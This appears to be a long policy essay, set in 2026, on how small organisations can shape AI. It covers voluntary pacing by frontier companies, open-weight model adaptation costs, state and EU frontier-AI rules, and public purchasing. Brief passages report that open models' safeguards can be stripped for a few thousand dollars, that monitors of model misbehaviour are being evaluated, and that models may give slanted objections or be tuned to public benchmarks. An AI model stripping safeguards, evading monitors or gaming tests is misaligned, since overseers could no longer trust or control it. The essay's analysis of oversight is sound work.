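On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which described this pressure and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the full text and reports 1,224 signatories, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. By one early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff and about 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

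The signatories wanted the option to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This probably helped persuade so many people to sign, including several senior executives. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, thought the wording far too mild for a technology that some experts expect to destroy civilisation. He pointed out that if engineers disagreed in the same way about a bridge's safety, the authorities would close it immediately.

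### Promises, acts and laws in 2026

The next table lists the main events of the year, with who has to comply as a result.

| Month | What happened | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused its model training | Nobody, since OpenAI acted by choice |
| July | Employees asked for tools to pace AI | Nobody |
| September | Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have | Anthropic, by its own promise |
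| September | Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The signatories, but not by law |
| September | The White House took steps towards an AI incident hotline with China | The two governments, but only on reporting incidents |
| November | Anthropic announced a training delay and a 14-day wait | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| November | OpenAI's leaders called for agreed limits | Nobody |

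The accord came closest to a common rule. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to outside evaluation and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). In the two-company example, such a promise changes nothing unless a company that broke it would lose staff, customers or reputation.

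Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. At the pace METR has recently measured, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic was in a close race, and no law required it to wait. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic was winning the race, and a company that is behind may be less patient.

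Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes a way to redirect competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. The method relies on competition for staff, which would continue under a law against racing. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures.

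### What the proposed limits would do

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and he suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a shorter version of the proposed one.

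Such a wait delays a company's next model by less than the length of the wait. Suppose a company would take 180 days to build its next model with help from an old one, but only 90 with help from the model it has just finished. During a 14-day wait it keeps working with the old model, so the next model arrives 7 days late. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make it 30 to 45 days late.

Meanwhile, the ten-person group could use the new model in its argument analyser as soon as the company released it. The rule would slow AI that builds AI more than it would slow assistive tools, so it could change which advances first as well as the overall speed.

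Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their models become, with proof of adequate safeguards before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better.

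A badly chosen limit on AI could unintentionally steer it towards autonomy. If the limit were on perplexity, for example, a company that had reached it could still use reinforcement learning, which favours agents, to make its models better at finishing tasks even if they got no better at predicting text.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets regulators to serve its own interests. The charge fits some of the rules better than others. A $5 million audit would be a minor expense for a company that spends billions, but it could put a start-up training its first large model out of business. A required wait before the strongest models help build their successors would mainly affect the companies that own those models. Karpf also distrusts the companies' motives, but concludes that they should not be the ones policing the industry.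 Sacks's charge does not support determinism, because rules can protect the leading companies only if rules can restrain competition.

Companies cannot easily restrain competitive pressure on their own. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. An OpenAI employee who signed the July letter mentioned antitrust law, which is partly meant to stop competitors from agreeing to limit competition.

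American rules would not bind Chinese companies either. Amodei welcomed the planned hotline, which would help governments talk about an incident but would not limit what either country builds. His September plan also asks democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though he acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify.

Amodei thinks that stopping AI is infeasible, and says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. He therefore largely agrees with Barnett and colleagues that AI will arrive, but disagrees with them about how much people can change when it arrives and what form it takes.

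### The part that small groups played

Small groups contributed most clearly by inspecting AI companies. Amodei names METR, a non-profit, as an example of the evaluators that companies should give access to, and calls this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A frontier company could easily pay to run the same tests itself, but rivals would have little reason to believe its results, so an independent evaluator is harder to replace than most software. METR has competitors, though, so without it the industry would probably have found another evaluator, perhaps with less experience.

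Individuals are harder to credit. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) traces September's push for reform to one researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". But Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026), and the employees had published their letter in July. Coxon may have brought the push forward by some weeks, but the campaign began before the resignation.

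### What would count for each side

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so the proposals may soon face a vote. But passing a law would not settle whether competitive pressure can be restrained. Congress could set limits that no company was about to reach, and AI could also slow down because investors ran out of money.

Determinists would have a strong case if Anthropic dropped its 14-day wait as soon as a rival overtook it, or if American companies kept to a limit and Chinese companies took the lead. Their opponents need evidence of restraint that is expensive and lasts. The best evidence would be a government holding back a model that its maker expected to be very profitable, while the leading American and Chinese companies all kept to the same limit for a year or more.

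Even that would leave much of Barnett and colleagues' view intact, since they accept that people can delay a technology. Their claim about order would fail if a limit held back agents for several years while assistive tools kept improving and came into wide use. Their claim about form would be in doubt if, ten years after agents could decide more cheaply whether to close clinics, a large country still left those decisions to officials and had not become poorer than its neighbours as a result.

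## What small actors can do with open-weight models

A small group that can start from a capable model somebody else has trained doesn't have to wait for a law or a frontier company's promise. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A ministry could run such a model on its own servers, so its officials could safely give it confidential case files. The ten-person group could change how the model behaves and keep using it after its maker had moved on.

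The download usually doesn't include a full account of how the model was trained, though. None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. The group therefore can't find out which examples taught a model to flatter people, or rebuild the model without them.

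### From a base model to an assistant or agent

A base model has only learned to continue text. If an official asks it whether to close a clinic, it may reply with more questions, because questions often come in lists. Developers usually turn it into something more useful in three steps:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model worked examples and adjust its weights to make the example answers more likely.
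2. In preference training, they use human feedback, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.
3. In reinforcement learning on scored tasks, the model learns much of what makes it a good agent, especially when the tasks take many steps and involve software tools.

Starting from a base model avoids the choices its developer made in these steps, but the group would have to teach the model how to hold a conversation. Some companies also don't publish the base model. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 only in its finished form. For an argument analyser, it is much easier to fine-tune a finished assistant on a few thousand examples of good objections.

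A small group can save memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them, a method called low-rank adaptation. For example, a grid of weights with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns contains 25 million numbers. The group would train two thin grids, 5,000 × 16 and 16 × 5,000, then multiply them together and add the result to the original. The two thin grids contain 160,000 numbers in total, 0.64% as many as the original.

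### What adaptation costs

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose the group fine-tunes a model with 27 billion parameters on 2,000 examples of 4,000 tokens each, going through them three times. That takes

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (24 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations and the run costs about $5.40. Small runs often waste most of a chip's time, so ten times as much, $54, is a safer estimate.

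The table applies the same rental price to Epoch AI's estimates of the computing that went into three large models.

| Training run | Operations | Cost at the same rental price |
|---|---|---|
| The group's fine-tuning | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | $5.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $92 million |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $690 million |

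Epoch AI labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, and the costs leave out salaries and failed experiments. Even so, the gap between the first row and the others is very large.

More ambitious adaptation costs more than $54. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the computing needed to turn its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it had reported for training V3. Removing a model's safeguards can cost less. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), people can strip them from the latest model by the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) for a few thousand dollars in computing.

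A $1 million grant could support the group for a year as follows. The salaries and hourly rates are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 10 people × $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Examples written by former officials | 2,000 × 1 hour × $50 | $100,000 |
| Testing | 500 briefings × 2 reviewers × 1 hour × $50 | $50,000 |
| Running the model for users | 2 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 | $35,040 |
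| Fine-tuning | 100 runs × $54 | $5,400 |
| Total | | $990,440 |

Computing is only 4% of this budget. Almost all the rest pays for people who can recognize a good objection, and a small actor who downloads a model still has to find those people.

Training an agent would use up the grant much faster. At the prices quoted earlier, each reinforcement-learning task costs $200–2,000 to make and about $2,400 in computing to train on, so 100 tasks would cost $260,000–440,000. A small model should need less computing. Training a model like Kimi K2.5 from scratch would take eight such grants for the computing alone.

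### How far open models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that its score matched one Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's index gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

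The lag tends to look longer on questions that developers can't have seen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models on nine benchmarks, two of them private. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8–10 months on private ones and 4–6 months on public ones. One likely reason is that some developers have tuned their models, deliberately or not, to the public tests. The lag also varies by subject. In cybersecurity it was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy, so they leave out the stronger ones that frontier companies keep to themselves.

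How much a four-month lag matters depends on the product. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on METR's tasks, which means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. A company that sells agents to work unsupervised for a day would notice the difference. An argument analyser does a few minutes' work on each briefing. The lag delays this tool by a few months, but matters much less once open models are good enough for that work.

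### Who uses open models

Open models are already a normal part of commercial software. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, but its survey also found that open models reached finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. The most common complaint was the cost of computing and infrastructure (27%), while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. On Vercel, a platform for running web applications, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

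Price explains much of this. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 also scored higher than Claude Fable 5 in one test of web design.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They concluded that these models were already widely used, though their use was hard to track, and that companies chose them because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Airbnb told the investigators that it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one of its customised models summarises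 roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. Neither company had paid the models' developers, so sales figures don't include this use.

The chairs compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which was cheap to install and cost billions to remove. They want an American alternative and limits on federal purchasing. Their three case studies (the third is Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor) show that large companies will trust important work to a model they have downloaded and adapted themselves, but can't show how common such use is across the economy.

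### Three tests of shaping AI

"Shaping AI" with an open model could mean building a different system, getting it widely used, or changing what frontier companies build. Building a different system is the easiest of these, and a group can do it without coming close to the hardest, which is changing what frontier companies build.

Small actors have built AI systems that differ from those of frontier companies. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. This tool is assistive, because the farmer still decides what to do about the plant. Both systems serve people whom frontier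 companies had little reason to serve, though neither is much like a large language model.

But a typical adapted model has hardly any users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted 2.96 million of them by the end of July 2026. Of these, 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads each.

Unsloth, which two brothers started, is one small actor that has passed this test. It publishes compressed versions of other developers' models that run on cheaper hardware and are ready for fine-tuning. A Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth third as a source of models for others to build on, behind Alibaba's Qwen and Google. But Unsloth makes all kinds of AI easier to run, so it has probably done more to spread AI than to change its direction.

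A clearer change went in the opposite direction, toward more autonomous AI. In June 2026, the developer DeepReinforce released Ornith-1.0-35B, a coding agent trained to improve both its solutions and the scaffold it uses to find them. It had 1.14 million downloads in less than four weeks, according to *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026). Downloads are a crude measure, since one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times. Still, a developer far less famous than Alibaba quickly reached a large audience with an autonomous agent.

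There seems to be no documented case of a small group's adapted model changing what a frontier company builds. The nearest examples involve much larger actors, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. 华尔街见闻 argues that the success of Chinese open models pushed American giants to return to open releases. Open models do let small groups produce evidence that companies may find hard to ignore. In October, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 per attack. This result might persuade software companies to ship fixes faster, but it is too early to tell.

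### Dependence on the companies that release models

A sceptic can point out that small groups have no say in which models exist. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, while Google's had 418 million and Meta's 227 million in 2026. A change of plan at one company could affect a huge number of projects. Alibaba already offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service, and Meta, once the best-known publisher of open models, did the same with Muse Spark in April. The House chairs report that some large commercial users must negotiate separate agreements under new licences, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Investors may also want changes. Z.ai was worth $65 billion in July 2026 but had revenue of only $105 million the year before, according to CAISI (2026).

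But nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If all releases stopped tomorrow, the argument analyser would keep working, though a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months within a year. A complete stop also looks unlikely because the publishers have different motives. Nvidia and AMD, for example, release models partly to show what their chips can do. Amazon published Ergo's weights as recently as 1 December. If one company stops, another may well take its place, so replaceability helps small groups here.

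### Models already trained to act

Many of the best open models are trained to work autonomously. Z.ai designed GLM-5.2 for coding agents, and in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as Anthropic's models. The Open Source Initiative warns in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that the original developer's decisions become the defaults for everyone else who lacks access to the training data and code.

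The group can deal with part of this easily. Its own software controls whether the model can send an email or change a file, so even a model trained as an agent can't act alone if the group gives it no tools. The model's habits are harder to change. A model that has learned to finish tasks may rush to a recommendation when the official needs an argument. Fine-tuning on good examples should help. Safeguards can be stripped out cheaply, which suggests that a little training can override a habit that took far more to instil.

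That only works for habits the group knows about. The House chairs warn that Chinese models can differ from American ones in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. A model might raise weaker objections to policies that its maker's government favours, and the group would notice only if its test briefings covered such policies. It should plant flaws in test briefings on politically sensitive subjects and compare several models before choosing one.

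### Rivals with the same model

Anyone who wants to automate benefit decisions can also download the model and fine-tune it for $54. This is the sceptic's most serious point, because open weights make both assistive tools and agents cheaper.

How open-weight models affect the direction of AI depends on who could not have afforded to build anything without them. A company with investors and a large automation contract can pay for a closed model. The Māori broadcaster could not have hired a frontier company to build what it wanted, and neither could most groups working on tools that nobody expects to profit from. Free models should therefore help neglected uses more in proportion, though they may still help agents more in absolute terms because more people are building agents. It would be worth a small grant to count how many of the 170,000 or so models derived from Qwen assist people and how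 many act alone, which nobody seems to have done.

If the group published its examples, rivals could also copy the analyser very quickly because they would only need to repeat the training, but officials would still benefit.

Switching to a new model also costs the group less than the sceptic might expect. New models can make hand-built tools obsolete, but the group keeps its examples and can train the next model on them for another $54. Testing costs more, at $50,000 for reviewers to go through all 500 briefings again or $10,000 for a sample of 100. The group also needn't switch with every release. In August, none of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had been released in 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), although older models have had longer to be built into other software.

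### Evidence of steering as well as savings

Airbnb's experience is good evidence that open models save money, but it does little to show that they let anyone steer AI, because a closed model could presumably have answered the same guests at a higher price. To show that open weights made a difference to the system itself, the group would need to give a closed model its own best instructions and a selection of its examples, then test both models on the same briefings. If the closed model does just as well, the group has steered by collecting good examples, and the open model has only saved it money.

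To test the effect of wide use, a funder could offer the analyser to twenty departments, choose ten by lot to receive it first, and check a year later how many decisions officials in each set of departments still made themselves. If a frontier company later added a similar feature, the group behind the analyser could claim some influence, provided the company had no earlier plans for the feature and either adopted the group's published tests or had engineers who credited its work.

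Cuts in the price of closed models would also help show why officials use the analyser. If they dropped it as soon as closed models became as cheap as open ones, its main attraction was probably the price. If they kept it because it gave them counterarguments when other products did not, the group would have provided something that the market had not.

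## Small organisations' influence through regulation and public purchasing

The ten-person group could also influence software it never builds or sells. Suppose it writes a test for any product that recommends refusing someone a benefit. To pass, the product must show the official the strongest argument for paying the benefit. If a regulator or public buyer adopts the test, every supplier it covers has to pass, however small the group's share of the market.

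If 200 departments use such products and the group wins 5% of the market with its own tool, it reaches 10 of them. If a regulator adopts the test and four-fifths of departments end up with products that pass, it reaches 160. But if the chance of adoption is only 10%, the expected number is 16, and if lobbyists remove half of what makes the test useful, the expected benefit is about the same as that of the full test in 8 departments. On these figures, drafting a rule does about as much good on average as selling software, but could do far more if the regulator adopts it.

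### From a proposal to law

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea of a frontier safety policy in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A company would say in advance which dangerous capabilities its safeguards could not handle, and test its models for them. If a model developed such a capability before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop scaling up. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and Holden Karnofsky with help on the framing. It did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, but hoped they would give regulators tested practices to start from and experienced people to hire.

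Anthropic published the first such policy that same month. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Similar requirements then appeared in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The table compares METR's proposal with California's law and the EU code.

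| METR's proposal, 2023 | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Publish the thresholds the company uses to identify catastrophic risks | Decide whether systemic risks are acceptable |
| Say which protections those capabilities call for | Describe safeguards and the security of model weights | Set a security goal and meet it |
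| Test for early warning signs | Summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | Test new models, usually with outside evaluators |
| Pause if protections fall behind | Review the assessments when deciding on release | Develop or release a model only if the risks are acceptable |
| Let outsiders check | Publish the policy and explain changes within 30 days | Report to the European AI Office |

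California's law leaves out the pause and "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The EU code keeps more of the original idea. *Indicator Risk Governance* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) explains that companies that sign the code agree to base go/no-go decisions on whether the risks are acceptable. But California did make companies' promises binding, whereas in 2023 METR could only ask companies to keep them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own published policy.

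A resemblance between texts doesn't show who influenced whom, and the people involved give different accounts. METR says it introduced the concept. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, his office credits a working group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, says the bill codifies commitments companies had already made, and doesn't mention METR. Anthropic also said the law would formalise what it and many other frontier companies were already doing.

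These accounts are compatible. METR could have influenced the companies, and the companies' practices could have influenced legislators who never read METR's proposal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine frameworks, attributes their similarity to overlap among the people who worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's earlier bill, SB 1047, and then chaired the EU working group on technical risk mitigation. Many of the same civil society groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, some with money from the same philanthropists.

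### The groups behind California's bill

Three advocacy groups can claim more direct credit for SB 53. The Assembly committee names Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors. Kroeger (2022) explains in *Groups as Lawmakers* that sponsors in California are outside people or groups that write a bill and find a legislator to introduce it. But we can't tell from the committee's list which sentences these groups wrote, and Encode AI (2025) said that the main additions of July 2025 drew on the working group's recommendations.

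This route into law is surprisingly ordinary. Kroeger found that outside sponsors backed 40% of the bills that California's legislators introduced between 1993 and 2014, and more than 60% of those that became law. In the 2013–14 session, 67% of sponsored bills became law, compared with 43% of all bills, according to KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*. If sponsors backed 40% of bills in that session too, the success rate of the others was only

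(43 − 0.4 × 67) ÷ 0.6 = 27%.

Some of this gap probably exists because groups prefer bills that are likely to pass anyway. Kroeger still found a link between sponsorship and success after matching similar bills, although matching can't account for unrecorded differences. Legislators used fewer of these bills as they gained experience, which suggests that groups partly supply expertise that newcomers lack.

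### How California's text reached New York

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of harm. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul replaced the bill's text with one that closely followed SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). AI companies had been pressing for a law more like California's, and Hochul had ten days, not counting Sunday, to sign the bill, veto it or agree changes with its sponsors.

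A deadline and a ready draft helped the text spread, but they also helped the companies that preferred it. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, published by Transformer, quotes a source who said California's SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling. City & State New York (2025) reports that legislative leaders then won back some of what Governor Hochul had removed. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and to publish more detailed policies.

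Hochul signed New York's act on 19 December. Its main model was a California bill, sponsored by three small groups, that had become law within the previous three months.

### Evaluators working for governments

Governments also use small organisations' tests and expertise directly. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has used a METR dataset to check how reliably automated monitors detect bad behaviour by models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

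This work is cheap by the industry's standards. METR said each of its three main research programmes could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The total of $15 million is about a fifty-thousandth of the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast for the year.

An evaluator that helps write rules may also create demand for its own services. The EU code tells companies to have outside evaluators test most new frontier models, and recommends giving them at least twenty working days of access. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models, so its conflict of interest is less serious than that of a commercial evaluator, which would have more to gain.

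### Whether officials would have found another text

Europe and California would probably have regulated frontier AI without METR. The EU AI Act contained broad duties that somebody had to turn into specific measures. Governor Newsom commissioned expert advice on a new approach when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The computing-power threshold that determines which models California's law covers came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

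By July 2025, there were three state bills that all emphasised transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The bills were not independent, so their similarity is not a clear case of multiple discovery. All three moved away from the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and CSIS reports that leading state legislators coordinated their efforts. The bills are good evidence that officials wanted legislative text, but weaker evidence that each state would have arrived at the same text alone.

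METR may therefore have changed the form of these laws more than their timing. In 2023, OpenAI was calling for governments to license powerful models, and SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut theirs down. Without safety policies that companies had already accepted, legislators might have returned to one of those ideas, or passed nothing. CSIS found that the most burdensome bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice passed, so it seems quite likely that another such bill would have failed too. California took a year to get from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53, so a further year is a reasonable guess for the delay another failure would have caused.

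Someone who wanted licensing might conclude that METR made it less likely by giving legislators a milder option. Readers raised a similar worry in 2023, and METR edited its proposal to say that it did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation. The criticism of METR is convincing only if licensing had a real chance of passing.

The sponsors of SB 53 were probably easier to replace. Wiener had already introduced one frontier AI bill and might well have found other groups to help with the next. Expertise in testing models is scarcer than the ability to draft a bill, and a regulator can't quickly copy it from another state.

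### Lobbying, enforcement and federal overrides

Legislators made SB 53 much weaker before passing it. To meet opponents' concerns, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue at which the strictest duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, the largest fine for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company can also reduce its risk of a fine by promising less in its policy, although it must publish and justify any important change.

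The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act faced similar pressure. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) claims that technology companies spent millions lobbying against the bill, and a pro-AI political group ran advertisements against Alex Bores, one of its sponsors. Mandatory audits disappeared from that bill too. But by the time of CSIS's comparison, Illinois legislators had approved S.B. 315 with mandatory audits still in it, so a requirement dropped in two states can still pass the legislature in a third.

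European enforcement may also start slowly. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the code in August 2026. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker expected a gradual process because companies can't change their practices immediately.

In the United States, Congress could cancel the state laws. It dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill in 2025, and an attempt to add one to the annual defence bill also failed, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. President Trump then signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

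More recent proposals to override state laws offer federal rules in exchange. A House draft from June would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

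If Congress copied the state texts, a federal law could multiply a small group's influence again, but it could also lock in their weaknesses nationwide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this objection to using California's law as the model. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think November's elections could bring a federal standard, but don't expect them to end the patchwork of state laws.

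### Public purchasing

A public buyer can often act without a new law by writing a requirement into a contract. Any supplier that wants the contract then has to meet the requirement.

Web accessibility is a good precedent from outside AI. In 2008 the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body with a small staff, published guidelines for making websites usable by disabled people. In 2017 a US agency called the Access Board wrote them into the standards for technology that federal agencies buy, build or use. Those agencies spend roughly $100 billion a year on information technology, though the guidelines apply to only part of it.

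The consortium had advantages that the ten-person group lacks, because its members include large technology companies. It was also partly replaceable, since the Access Board had issued its own standards in 2000 and federal buyers would have had accessibility rules anyway. The newer guidelines gave these buyers a better text, which suppliers could also use for customers in other countries.

Public buyers have started to share contract terms for AI. The city of Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithms in 2018, and these became the basis for European model clauses in 2023, which include requirements for human oversight. Amsterdam is a city government rather than a small actor, but a small group could have drafted something similar. The clauses are voluntary, so how much spending they cover depends on how many buyers put them into contracts.

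OpenAI has offered free licences to US government bodies, and 23 million people qualify. At the normal price of $15 a month each, those licences would cost about $4.1 billion a year. If the government made the group's test a condition of this single agreement, OpenAI would have to meet it for all 23 million people. But because the licences are free, the government has no licence fees to withhold if OpenAI refuses.

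The group may do better to start with a smaller contract. An official with a tender due next month has little time to invent a test for counterarguments and may welcome one that another department has already tried. The group would then have evidence to show a larger buyer or a regulator.

### Safer agents or more assistive tools

Most of these laws govern how frontier companies manage danger, not what kind of AI they build. A company can comply with SB 53 while selling agents that do an official's whole job. The law does treat some autonomy as a catastrophic risk, including cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This may make companies more careful with their agents, but it gives them no reason to sell argument analysers instead.

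SB 53 could help toolmakers more through CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for research and AI that benefits the public. California's legislature still has to fund it.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems come much closer to steering. They cover software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and require its makers to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. But the EU postponed these duties in July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. For uses such as benefit decisions, they will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

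That sixteen-month delay is long given how quickly AI is improving. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 22-fold in that time. Departments may reorganise their work around AI agents before the duties begin, and then find it expensive to bring officials back.

The duties may also achieve little if "oversight" comes to mean having an official approve every recommendation without reading it. A stricter rule could require departments to slip a few cases with known mistakes into the queue and record how many the officials catch. The ten-person group already plants flaws in briefings to test its analyser, so it could draft such a rule now, and a willing department could put it in its next contract without waiting until 2027.

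## Training people and changing where they work

A department that wants such a rule in its next contract needs people to write it and to check whether suppliers comply. A small organisation can train those people. The ten-person group might teach thirty young officials and engineers to test whether software gives an official the best case against a decision. The group's tool may be obsolete in two years, but by then some of the thirty may be buying software for ministries or designing it at frontier companies, and they may still care about the problem.

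### The scarcity argument

Drago considers talented people one of the main levers for steering AI, because so few can advance the frontier that money doesn't reliably produce better AI. One researcher refused a billion-dollar offer from Meta, and according to Drago, Meta reportedly had to add another $500 million. Drago also thinks this scarcity explains why Mechanize calls full automation inevitable. A company that needs recruits benefits if they believe somebody else would do the work anyway.

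The offer shows how much frontier companies value a few people, but a small organisation can't easily exploit that. A funder could make 1,500 grants of $1 million with the same $1.5 billion. The researcher's initial refusal suggests that such people want more than money, but the second answer suggests that enough money can persuade them.

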